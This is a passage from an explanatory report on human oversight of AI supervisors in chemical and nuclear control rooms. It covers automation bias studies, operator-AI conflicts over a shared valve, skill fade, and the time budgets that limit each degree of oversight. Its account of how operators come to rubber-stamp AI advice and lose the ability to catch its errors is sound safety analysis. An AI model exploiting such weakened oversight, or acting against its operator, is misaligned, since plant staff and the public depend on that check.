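| Less severe outcome | No | Yes | No |
| Fewer participants failing | No | No | No |

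Participants who had the AI switched to manual control much faster than those who had only the procedures. They took 107 seconds on average versus 276 with the tank fault, and 63 versus 267 with the nitrogen fault. Saving about three minutes is useful when a fault leaves twenty. But the AI gave no measurable help in the alarm flood, where operators need it most. The only significant change there was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

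Sorting the alarms by priority, which needs no AI, may have helped more in the flood, because fewer people failed in the second group than in the first. But this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of them would probably look significant by chance.

### Workload and awareness

The AI seems to have made the work easier. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measured 41 participants on the same simulator. Those with the AI had smaller pupils during critical alarms, which usually indicates less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Less effort could leave operators with spare capacity to notice other problems, but it could also mean that the participants had stopped thinking hard about the plant.

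The results on situation awareness make the second explanation plausible. Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without the AI, apparently in the same experiment, and found that those with it were less aware of the situation. The paper's abstract, however, describes an increase. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. The team suggests that people who work through a full procedure take longer but understand the fault better.

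Some of the difference in awareness between participants with and without the AI could come from what observers asked them during the faults, and when. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) give the questions in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Participants without the AI had to say, for example, which alarm they should check first and why. Those with the AI had to say what its suggestion was about, and observers asked them as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth.

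The two analyses also disagree about overall performance. Abbas and colleagues averaged the three faults and found performance slightly better without the AI, while Amazu and colleagues found it better with the AI for the first two faults. For those two, the overall measure depends only on how quickly people cleared the alarm, so it doesn't provide separate evidence that they made better decisions.

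### What these experiments leave open

Many participants who had the AI preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time. The AI's instructions were shortened from the same procedures, but people who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought they conflicted. According to Amazu and colleagues, those people then tended to stop using the AI. The way a screen presents good advice can therefore lead operators to ignore it.

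The experiments tested only whether people would take good advice. The researchers treated the AI's settings as close to optimal and counted departures from them as errors, so participants had little chance to show they could catch a serious mistake by the AI. The experiments also never tested the AI alone. For the first two faults, an AI that carried out its own advice might have done at least as well as the pair, and faster.

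None of the participants were working operators. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, who had an hour of training followed by an hour of tests. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier nuclear study with similar results, in which a decision aid reduced errors by 25%, but its 32 participants were also graduate students. Experienced operators might gain less speed because they already know the procedures, and they might be better at recognising bad advice. But over years of use, they might also get used to following the AI's advice.

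### When the AI is badly wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested what happens when AI advice is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes their experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patients from vital signs, laboratory results and other data. They judged some patients without AI. For others, they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

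Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Performing well meant giving high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Performance improved by 50 to 60% when the AI's predictions were more accurate, and fell by more than 100% when the predictions were most wrong.

Ohio State University gives these percentages without the formula used to calculate them. A fall of more than 100% could mean that errors more than doubled, or that people worried more about stable patients than about those in danger, but it does not mean that every judgement was wrong.

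The AI's notes made little difference. Participants mostly followed its prediction, which the screen showed as a solid red bar, even when the notes pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Explanations help operators catch an AI's mistakes only if operators use them to question the recommendation, and a bold recommendation gives them a reason not to.

A rough calculation shows why average performance can be misleading. Suppose good advice improves operators' performance by 55% and bad advice reduces it by 100%. The AI then helps overall if it is right more than about 65% of the time. If it is right in 95% of familiar upsets, the average gain is 0.95 × 55 − 0.05 × 100, or about 47%. If it is right in only 40% of novel events, the same calculation gives a 38% loss. Because novel events are rare, the plant's average would still look excellent, even though the AI would be making operators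 worse at handling the events that are the main reason for keeping them. These figures treat all advice as either very good or very bad, so a real AI's effect would be less extreme.

Not everything in the nursing study applies to a plant. The participants judged fixed cases and did not see the results of their decisions, while operators can watch the pressure respond. Operators also work in crews, and interlocks can block some dangerous commands. The tendency to let a prominent recommendation outweigh the evidence probably carries over, because it comes from how people read a screen under uncertainty. Neither the nurses nor the AI were better in every case, so each had something to add, but the participants often failed to recognise when the AI was wrong.

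### Conflict between operator and AI

An operator who recognises a mistake may have to work against the AI. *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023), a doctoral thesis supervised by Khan, studies how such conflicts develop. One of its simulated examples is a separator, a vessel in which gas leaves at the top and oil at the bottom.

Suppose the AI's level sensor starts to read too high. The true level is normal, so when the AI opens the oil outlet to lower it, the level falls too far. The operator's separate gauge now shows a low level while the AI's sensor shows a high one. When they compare readings, each treats the other's as wrong. The operator then closes the outlet and the AI opens it again, so a difference in what they observe has led them to interpret the situation differently and then to act against each other.

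The conflict gets harder to resolve at each step. At first, a third gauge could show which reading is false. Once the operator and the AI are both moving the same valve, the level swings up and down, and the original fault is hard to separate from the effects of their opposing adjustments. The disagreement stays the same size if the sensor is always wrong by 10 centimetres, but if the sensor drifts by a centimetre a minute, the gap reaches 20 centimetres in twenty minutes. Wen therefore examines when a conflict shrinks, grows or needs someone to resolve it.

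A cyberattacker can deliberately cause a conflict between the operator and the automatic control. In the thesis's second example, a stirred reactor, the attacker changes a sensor reading, a set value or a valve command, or delays or blocks the signals. Each side may then have good reason to treat the other as at fault.

Wen concludes that conflict is less visible than an ordinary equipment fault and can raise the risk quickly and severely. The evidence comes from simulations of manual control against conventional automatic control, so it shows how a conflict could unfold but not how often one would arise with a modern AI. A reasoning model could explain why it distrusts the operator's gauge, which might settle the dispute sooner or might persuade the operator to give up a correct view.

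Disagreement between the operator and the AI is also useful. If both had relied on the faulty sensor, they would not have disagreed, and there would have been no warning. Giving both the same information to prevent all conflict would remove the plant's best chance of discovering that the information is false.

### Who should prevail when nobody can check

If the event is ambiguous and there is no time for another measurement, it may be better to ask which mistake would be worse than who is more likely to be right. On the acetone reactor, the safety system has stopped the heating, but the operator's screen shows a normal 2.8 bar. Someone has to decide whether to restore the heat. Let p be the chance that the pressure really is high, H the harm from heating the reactor in that case, and C the cost of leaving the heat off needlessly. Restoring the heat is worthwhile only if:

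p × H < (1 − p) × C, or p < C / (C + H)

If H is a thousand times C, turning the heat on is justified only when p, the chance that the alarm is real, is below about one in a thousand. An operator or an AI that is 99% sure the alarm is false should still leave the heat off, because p is then one in a hundred.

This suggests a rule for such plants. Either the operator or the AI may move the plant towards its safe state alone, but both must agree to move it away from that state. The rule would lead to more needless stops, since either could cause one, and shutdowns carry risks of their own. It also fails if both rely on the same false reading and agree to restore the heat, so the independent interlock is still necessary.

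Some plants have no obviously safe default action. If the liquid level in an oil and gas separator is too low, gas can escape through the oil outlet, and if it is too high, oil can enter the gas line. Neither opening nor closing the oil outlet is therefore a safe default. Stopping the flow into the separator might be, if the rest of the plant can tolerate it. When a nuclear plant needs continued cooling, doing nothing is unsafe, and someone must have the final say on what to do.

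The plant has to decide before an event whether the operator or the AI gets the final say when they disagree, since there will be no time to argue during it. Ideally, it would go to whichever had done better in tests on similar ambiguous events, but nobody has yet compared crews and AI on the same events. The operator and the AI also have access to different evidence. An operator who can phone a colleague beside the vessel may learn something that no sensor reports, while an AI can compare dozens of signals during that call. Until there is better evidence, the case for giving the operator the final say rests more on accountability than on proven ability.

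### Designing and testing the pair

One way to reduce automation bias is to show people the evidence before the recommendation. Amazu and colleagues advise that operators should not see the AI's suggestions immediately, but rely on their own judgement first and ask for help if they can't resolve the problem. Some evidence from outside control rooms supports this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or request it. Explanations alone reduced this reliance less. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so operators may try to get around them.

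Showing the recommended action later also loses some of the AI's main benefit in the formaldehyde experiments, where it got people to act sooner. A control room could therefore wait a minute or two before showing the recommended action when the plant is far from a limit, and show everything immediately when it is close.

The display could also show when the AI is outside the range in which it works well. Morey, Rayo and Woods want machines to reveal a mismatch with the real world even when they have not detected it. For example, an AI might recommend opening the blowdown valve and predict that the pressure will fall to 3.2 bar within five minutes. If the screen plots this prediction beside the actual pressure, and the actual pressure rises to 3.6 bar, the operator can see that something in the AI's picture of the plant is wrong. This works only if the pressure reading is accurate and the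 operator still has time to try something else.

Rayo thinks that even well-designed systems need tests of people and AI together. The team calls this joint activity testing, and it should include cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. For a plant, that could mean giving the same simulated upsets to a crew alone, the AI alone and both together. Some upsets should include a wrong AI recommendation that other gauges contradict, and others should include a false reading that misleads both the crew and the AI. Testers should report the results separately for each kind of case, because the many upsets in which the AI is right would otherwise hide the few in which it misleads the crew.

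One round of tests would mostly measure the immediate effect. To measure habituation, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving the AI to different people at different times. Some would never receive it during the trial, and others would lose it partway through. A company could approximate this by introducing the AI one crew at a time and bringing every crew back to the simulator every few months. If the crews that had used it longest missed more of the planted errors than the newest users did, the company would know that their oversight was getting weaker, even if the plant had run without incident.

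## Skill fade and what slows it

If crews get worse at catching an AI's mistakes the longer they use it, the company has to find out why. An operator may have lost a skill, never learned it, or lost track of what the plant is doing. Practice can restore a faded skill, but an operator who never learned it needs full training. Neither helps an operator who has lost track of the plant after not looking at the trends for three hours.

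### Three operators and one blocked vent

Suppose the AI supervisor on the acetone reactor fails while the vent is becoming blocked, about twenty minutes before the pressure reaches its limit. An operator who ran the reactor by hand for ten years, but has not opened the blowdown valve since the AI was installed, would probably recognise the fault but hesitate over how to respond. An operator who joined last year and has only approved the AI's proposals might not think of the blowdown valve. Someone who practised this fault on a simulator last week could still lose ten minutes working out what the AI had already changed.

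Only the veteran has skill fade in the strict sense, because the recent recruit never learned the skills. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, treats skill fade as a failure to retrieve what a person once learned. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, draw on a theory that faded skills stay in memory but become harder to retrieve because newer knowledge competes with them. If so, a short refresher could bring back much of what the veteran knew.

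The two losses also happen at different speeds. A skill can fade within weeks or months, whereas missing skills spread through a workforce as people retire. If 5% of operators leave each year, fewer than half of those who once ran the unit by hand will remain after 14 years. A study that follows the same people over time would not detect this spread of missing skills.

A whole workforce can forget an event in the same way. The 2022 review describes a chemical plant that Hurricane Harvey flooded in 2017. Its operators could not keep a flammable material cold enough to prevent runaway decomposition, and it caught fire, endangering people up to 1.5 miles away. The site had flooded badly before, and the staff had prepared for the storm, but none of the experienced operators remembered how severe the earlier flooding had been.

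### Which skills fade fastest

The best-known summary of the research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. It found that after more than a year without using a skill, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Frank and Kluge note in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer* that the meta-analysis found procedural skills, the ability to carry out a sequence of steps, especially easy to forget. Starting up and shutting down a unit require such skills, and operators at a plant that runs well seldom do either.

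In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among sixteen airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding the next step, and recognising instrument failures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the aviation research the best-established template for what automation does to skill, and adds that automation makes people's minds wander more.

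Bainbridge worried that an operator out of practice would make the process swing around its target. The pilots' results suggest that the ability to diagnose a problem may fade before manual skill does, so the operator might open a valve smoothly but choose the wrong one. The comparison with flying is not exact, though, because an aircraft responds to the controls within seconds, while a distillation column may take many minutes. Controlling a column by hand therefore depends more on prediction, which is a mental skill.

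### Forgetting how to start a plant

The most detailed evidence from process control comes from a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas. In each of three experiments, Frank and Kluge taught 80 engineering students to start it up. The first group learned 13 steps in a fixed order, such as setting a valve's flow, waiting for a tank to fill and then switching on a heater. The second learned the same steps followed by one of two endings, depending on which temperature limit the plant crossed. The third carried out the 13 steps while watching another tank and correcting its level. As a side task, everyone also checked a tank level every 50 seconds.

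Training took two hours. A week later, a quarter of each group got no refresher, and the rest got one of three, each lasting about half an hour. Some practised the start-up four times with the manual. Some had a single attempt without it, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The others never touched the plant, but put the steps in order, looked for errors in a written sequence and labelled valves on a picture. Two weeks after the training, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average number of mistakes as a share of the most a person could make:

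| Refresher | Fixed order | Two possible endings | Two jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Exercises on the steps | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One test start-up | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Four practice start-ups | 26% | 35% | 35% |

At the end of training, the group averages had ranged from 11% to 27%. Output of purified gas fell even more steeply. Without a refresher, it fell from 337 to 83 litres among students who had learned the fixed order, and from 396 to 19 litres among those who had learned the two endings. With practice, it fell from 329 to 207 litres in the first group and from 378 to 106 in the second.

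These figures exaggerate the forgetting somewhat, because the earlier output came from each student's best of four attempts and the later output from the first attempt. Practice may also have worked better than the test only because there was more of it, since people who practised got four start-ups and the manual, while people who took the test got one start-up and no manual. Practice clearly beat the test on some measures, such as mistakes with the two endings, but not on others.

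The exercises on the steps helped least where the procedure branched. In that experiment, the students who had done them produced less than a litre on average, so hardly any got the plant running. Two earlier experiments by the same researchers, with 68 people in each, suggest why. Exercises and written tests helped people remember the procedure, but their ability to carry it out still declined moderately. Practising the start-up or demonstrating it to someone preserved that ability. An operator might therefore pass a written exam on an emergency procedure and still be unable to complete the procedure in time.

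The percentages are not reliable forecasts for a real control room, because students with two hours' training forget faster than operators with twenty years' experience. The experiments in the 2022 review also covered short periods, with the gap between training and retest averaging 17 weeks and never exceeding three years. Serious upsets at a given plant can be more than three years apart.

Few tests have been done in industry. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports two field studies from the chemical industry. In the first, 24 trainee technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors, responded faster and performed better in emergency scenarios. In the second, 45 people took part in three short game-based sessions at work, which rehearsed teamwork skills such as coordinating and sharing information. Vogel and colleagues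 conclude that both formats showed potential to counteract skill fade. The virtual-reality result is stronger evidence because it includes errors and response times, whereas the teamwork study measured people's use and awareness of the skills. Neither study is large enough to show how many accidents such training might prevent.

### Whether practice carries over to new faults

All three of Frank and Kluge's experiments retested people on the start-up procedure they had learned. They show that a refresher can preserve a practised procedure, but none tested people on a new fault, so they don't show whether practice also prepares operators for one.

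Psychologists distinguish temporal transfer, which is using a learned skill after a long gap, from adaptive transfer, which is changing the skill to fit a situation the person has never faced. For adaptive transfer, the operator needs to know why a procedure works as well as its steps, and has to find a useful resemblance between the new problem and an old one. For example, an operator who understands that cutting the heat slows gas production can use that knowledge when no outlet will open, even if every drill assumed a working valve.

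Frank and Kluge tested adaptive transfer on the same simulated plant. They trained 33 students in normal operation and, two weeks later, gave them a task that the training had not covered. Students with higher general mental ability did better. Memory did not predict performance, although it had in earlier studies where people only had to repeat a learned procedure.

With 33 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from memory. It also covered only people who had received no refresher, so it can't show whether one would have helped. But it does give a reason to doubt it, because if remembering the procedure contributes little to solving a new problem, a drill that mainly preserves that memory may not contribute much either.

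The nuclear simulator study supports this doubt. Nuclear operators must take regular refresher training, so the crews were in practice. Yet half or more of them missed the deadline when faults were compound or gauges were misleading. Restoring a faded skill can bring an operator back to the level of a well-trained crew, but that level was often not enough for the most confusing events.

### The colonoscopy study

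Little of this research involves AI, and the study people cite most often comes from medicine. Researchers in Poland measured how often experienced doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, during colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced an AI that points out such growths, and in 22.4% of 648 patients when they worked without the AI afterwards. With this many patients, chance alone would not easily explain the fall, but its true size could be from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

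Margondai and colleagues set out the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they search for growths. Only 19 doctors took part. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which fits poorly with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it.

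Even if the fall is real, it may have a cause other than skill fade. The two periods were only months apart, the doctors were experienced, and they still did some examinations unaided. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing to the right spot. An operator who waits for the AI to highlight a trend could develop the same habit without forgetting anything about the process. This habit might form faster than skills fade, and a plant could perhaps correct it faster too.

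### Learning with an AI and then losing it

Experiments from 2026 show more clearly what happens when people learn a task with AI and then have to do it alone. They are more relevant to recruits who have never run the reactor without the AI than to veterans.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object and slightly lowered the participant's score. The 75 people who never asked for help improved from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects a minute, while those who had asked for help finished at 3.4.

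People chose whether to ask for help, so weaker learners may have asked more. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a fairer test, and the effect there was less certain. Speed rose by 1.95 objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, and the difference between no help and cheap help met only a lenient statistical standard. Final accuracy was the same in all groups, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had any. A proportionally similar delay could matter when a plant is minutes from a limit, though it might not when an upset develops over hours.

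Wu and colleagues found that how often people asked the AI made no clear difference after accounting for initial ability and time spent reasoning alone. People who put in more independent effort tended to gain more. The study also found that people did worse without the AI than their performance with it suggested. A manager who judges a new operator by a good year with an AI supervisor could likewise overestimate how well the operator would do without it.

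Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested ways to change how people use AI help without removing it. Most of the 704 participants practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer on request. Everyone then took a test without it. Between exercises, some learners saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of success on the test by half, which would take someone from 50% right to about 60%. Awarding 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only 1 after seeing the full solution, had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test success.

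A plant could try something similar at almost no cost by telling operators each month how many of the AI's proposals they had accepted without opening the trend charts. But the learners were working on fractions, which have known answers, and they had no production target, so the idea would need a trial with operators. A bonus for working unaided looks less promising and could also tempt operators to refuse advice they need.

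Relying on a tool does not always erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. An AI that names the fault and proposes the remedy might do more damage because it also takes over the decision about what to do, whereas a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and the evidence so far does not support a stronger claim.

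There are concerns about skill fade in process plants but hardly any measurements of it. Chambers and colleagues list workforce deskilling among the possible risks of industrial AI, based on reports from survey respondents and the regulator's staff. HSE has since begun ThinkSHARP, a project on how handing mental work to AI affects human performance in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. The project is part of HSE's planned work for 2026/27, and Britain's AI Security Institute funds it. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete an anonymous survey by 17 April and to volunteer for interviews. HSE does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. The survey could reveal how people use AI in safety work, but people are poor judges of their own awareness, so researchers would need to test performance to establish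 whether skills have faded.

### How much fade a plant could afford

How much skill operators can lose before an AI stops making the plant safer depends mainly on how common and how harmful novel events are.

Suppose a plant has 100 events, of which 80 are familiar and 20 are novel. Operators used to mishandle 10% of the familiar ones. The AI takes these over and mishandles 1%, so the expected failures drop from 8 to 0.8, a gain of 7.2. The novel events fall to the operator either way. If the operator's failure rate on them rises by 0.36, that adds 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 failures, and the gain is gone. In general:

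largest affordable rise = (1 − n) × (0.10 − 0.01) / (n × h)

where n is the share of events that are novel and h is how many times as much harm a mishandled novel event does as a mishandled familiar one. If novel events are ten times as harmful, the affordable rise at n = 0.2 shrinks from 0.36 to 0.036. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Share of events that are novel | Equal harm | 10 times the harm | 100 times the harm |
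|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| 5% | above 1 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1% | above 1 | 0.89 | 0.089 |

A figure above 1 means that the plant would be safer with the AI even if the operator failed at every novel event. The same is true of the 0.89 figure if operators start from HEART's failure probability of 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task, because that probability can rise by only 0.45. So fear of skill fade should not rule out a good AI at a plant where novel events are rare and no worse than other events. The decision is much harder if those rare events could kill many people.

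Such a plant also has little hope of measuring whether its operators' skills have faded enough to cancel the AI's benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.55 to 0.586, testers would need about 3,000 simulator runs before the plant introduced the AI and another 3,000 afterwards, which no company will do. The tests a company could afford might all show no change.

This calculation does not account for the help the AI may give in novel events, for instance by flagging a false reading, which would make more skill fade acceptable. But it also omits the upsets the AI can cause and the times when it is out of service, when operators have to handle familiar events with skills they no longer practise.

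### What it costs to keep skills

Simulator drills have the best evidence for slowing skill fade. The time required is manageable, since half an hour a month for twenty operators comes to 120 hours a year, plus the instructor's time. The simulator is the larger expense, because engineers have to build it to match the plant and update it after every modification. Aviation, shipping and nuclear power require periodic refreshers, but Vogel and colleagues report that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. The experiments suggest that short, frequent sessions are worth trying, but Frank and Kluge retested people only a week or so after the refresher, so their results don't show how often an experienced operator needs one.

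Exercises on paper or on a screen are much cheaper, and operators could do them during a quiet shift. They seem adequate for a checklist that always runs in the same order. They are a bad substitute for practice in diagnosing upsets, because they gave poor results with a branching procedure.

Running the plant by hand at set times reduces efficiency. The distillation column at Yokkaichi uses 40% less steam under AI than under manual control, so manual control takes about two-thirds more. One eight-hour shift a month by hand would raise the column's steam use by about 0.7%, but if five crews took turns, each would practise only once every five months. Giving every crew a monthly shift would raise steam use by about 3.7%. In an interview quoted in the 2022 review, one operator wanted staffing planned so that "everyone does everything regularly".

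Operators who control the column by hand have to follow what it is doing, so manual running also restores their awareness of the current state of the process, which simulator practice can't. Manual running gives less practice in diagnosis, because on most days nothing goes wrong. A plant could add diagnostic practice by having operators write down what they think is happening before they see the AI's diagnosis. Where a process is too unstable for anyone to control by hand, operators could choose the set values instead of the AI but would have to leave the basic control loops running.

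Leaving some real upsets to operators would give them better practice but carry more risk. In the example above, letting them handle 8 of the 80 familiar events would add 0.72 failures. To offset that, the practice would have to lower their failure rate on novel events by 0.036, or by 0.0036 if those events were ten times as harmful. The required improvement is small, but nobody could measure it, and the plant would have to accept failures that the AI would probably have prevented.

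### Tests of running without the AI

Many companies assume that operators can switch to manual control if the AI fails. They can test this by having the crew turn the AI off, first on the simulator and then on the plant during a calm period, while the safety instrumented system stays active. The company sets a target beforehand, such as reaching steady operation within 30 minutes. It later extends the test to a full shift or to three days, since a cyberattack could disable the AI for that long.

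Before the test starts, staff should agree on which signs oblige them to switch the AI off, such as corrupted data or valve movements that swing back and forth. They should also agree on who may do so without asking, since some operators at Yokkaichi were unsure. The crew should know which screens and alarms will disappear when the AI is off. When the test ends, the AI can be restored in an advisory role first, so that engineers can compare its proposals with what the crew is doing.

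The test can also show why operators perform poorly. If veterans struggle at first and recover after a few sessions, their skills had probably faded. If only people hired after the AI arrived struggle, the company's training has a gap. If everyone does well on the simulator but badly in the first minutes on the plant, they had probably lost track of the plant's state. For that last comparison, the crew must not know the test date, because operators who expect a test will study the trends beforehand and look better prepared than they usually are.

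However, surprising operators adds risk, as does any period when they run equipment less steadily than the AI would. Each test may also reduce production. A manager whose bonus depends on output will find reasons to postpone the test, and nobody will notice the delay if the plant is running well.

### Rehearsing the unforeseen

Drills cannot include a fault that nobody has imagined, and more drilling on known faults can do harm. Practice makes a response faster and more automatic, even when the situation calls for a different one. At Three Mile Island, the operators had learned a response that was wrong for the accident they faced.

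Instructors can reduce this danger by including events in which the usual remedy is wrong. They might simulate the familiar signs of a blocked vent when the real cause is a drifting sensor, so that the crew has to find a reading that distinguishes the two. They could also combine faults that crews have met only separately, or take away instruments at random. The aim would be to practise methods that work for many causes, such as comparing inflow with outflow, which the operators at Milford Haven needed to do. The refresher experiments have not tested whether crews who train this way do better on faults they have never seen.

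Physical tasks may be easier to prepare for, because teams like those at Fukushima Daini can practise repairs without knowing which disaster will make them necessary. A control-room crew could likewise practise getting a reading from a local gauge when the screen is dark, or holding a unit steady for an hour while others look for the cause.

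## Which degrees of oversight are realistic

A well-practised operator can still fail if an upset develops faster than a person can respond. How much time, information, judgement and authority the operator needs depends on the degree of oversight, which ranges from an AI that only advises to one that acts alone. Time is the easiest of these needs to check in advance.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if:

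time until harm > time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + time for the plant to respond

The plant also takes time to respond, which is easy to overlook. When the heating stops on the acetone reactor, gas production takes six or seven minutes to halve, so the right decision three minutes before the limit may come too late. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the latest useful moment the "Last Time To Decide" and calculate it by subtracting the time an action needs from the deadline. For an overloaded power line, the deadline is when the line heats up enough to disconnect itself.

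A large gap between an alarm setting and a vessel's limit doesn't guarantee an operator much time to respond. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, simulated a column that separates xylene. Its pressure alarm was set at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure, and the vessel's limit was 5.3 bar. Yet when they blocked the vapour outlet, the pressure rose from the alarm setting to the limit in well under the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm. An overheating compressor and a draining column base also reached their limits in well under that time. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an operator's response to an alarm could not count as protection in any of the three cases.

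### How long an operator needs

Other published minimums vary, partly because they serve different purposes. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out when a plant may count an operator as an independent protection layer (IPL), which means assuming that the operator responds correctly at least nine times in ten. The operator should normally need no more than half the time available before harm occurs. The allowed time should exceed five minutes for a response from the control room, or ten if someone has to respond out in the plant.

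Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, is stricter. Under its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a nuclear plant's safety should not depend on any operator action for about 30 minutes after control room staff learn that protection is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes for actions outside the control room.

| Guidance | Situation | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
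| Bridges and colleagues | Response from the control room | Over 5 minutes to respond, so over 10 to harm |
| Bridges and colleagues | Response out in the plant | Over 10 minutes to respond, so over 20 to harm |
| EEMUA 191 | Safety alarm | 20–30 minutes |
| ONR | Nuclear control room | About 30 minutes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear, out in the plant | 60 minutes |

ONR's 30-minute rule makes designers build automatic protection that can cope alone just after an event begins, when operators face stress and many alarms at once and are most likely to make mistakes. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes does not come from an analysis of how long operators take.

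Bridges and colleagues also set the time for deciding what to do at five minutes if a simple process needs little diagnosis, and ten if the operator has to deduce the cause. In both cases they assume an unambiguous signal and a written guide. The ten-minute figure comes from nuclear research published in 1983, which suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and 99% within forty. The Halden crews did much worse when their gauges gave misleading readings.

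Bridges and colleagues give the operator no credit for handling a novel fault, however much time there is. An operator may still save the plant, but the company can't assume so in its risk calculation. Defenders of the operator consider people irreplaceable in these same events.

The evidence is better for familiar alarms. Three companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarm responses, and no operator failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. But the supervisor handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it. Each alarm was also drilled only a few times. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, and it takes 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

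### Three upsets

In one slow upset, the draining stripper tripped the Tennessee Eastman plant almost seven hours after GLM-5.2's last action. The table compares that case with one that takes ten minutes and another that takes twenty seconds. The times for each step are illustrative, except that the ten-minute case uses the five minutes that Bridges and colleagues allow for a simple decision.

| | Slow upset | Ten-minute upset | Twenty-second upset |
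|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 40 min | 1 min | 5 s |
| Diagnose and decide | 70 min | 5 min | 10 s |
| Act | 30 min | 1 min | 3 s |
| Plant responds | 60 min | 3 min | 5 s |
| Total needed | 200 min | 10 min | 23 s |
| Available | 414 min | 10 min | 20 s |

In the slow upset, the operator has time to get a second opinion and correct a first mistake. The ten-minute upset leaves no spare time even if everything goes well. In the fastest upset, an operator who recognised the problem in ten seconds would still be too late.

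An AI that names the fault immediately could cut diagnosis from five minutes to one, and the total time needed to handle the upset from ten minutes to six. But the operator would have used those four minutes to form an independent view. The AI can therefore make human approval possible in the time available, but largely by removing the independent judgement that would make the approval useful.

The blocked vent lies between these cases, with about twenty minutes before the safety system takes over. If that is the deadline, the operator should need no more than ten. The response, including a minute to notice the fault and a minute to act, takes seven minutes if the fault is familiar and twelve if the operator has to work out the cause. Only the first is fast enough, so whether the plant may count on its operator depends on how easily the operator can recognize a blocked vent.

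The time budget rules out some degrees of oversight, and the demands of the job weaken others:

| Degree | Hours | Ten minutes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides with advice | Realistic | Only for rehearsed faults, with no margin | Impossible |
| Human approves each action | Realistic if proposals are few | Possible, but with little independent checking | Impossible |
| AI acts, human can veto | Realistic with a long window and a clear alert | Mostly nominal | Impossible |
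| Human can only stop the plant | Realistic where stopping is safe | Realistic where stopping is safe and the signal is clear | Impossible |
| No human | Seldom necessary | Necessary as a backup | The only option |

### Deciding with advice

An operator who only receives advice from the AI still has to do everything in the time budget. This degree of oversight therefore demands the most time and skill, but it also keeps the operator in practice and makes the plant's safety least dependent on the AI.

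The operator also needs information that does not come through the AI. In slides on layers of protection, HSE (2016) warned that an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor is not an independent safeguard. Adding an AI adviser that reads the same sensor doesn't make the operator independent. On the acetone reactor, the operator would need the safety system's separate pressure reading on the screen, or a colleague who could read a gauge on the vessel.

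### Approving every action

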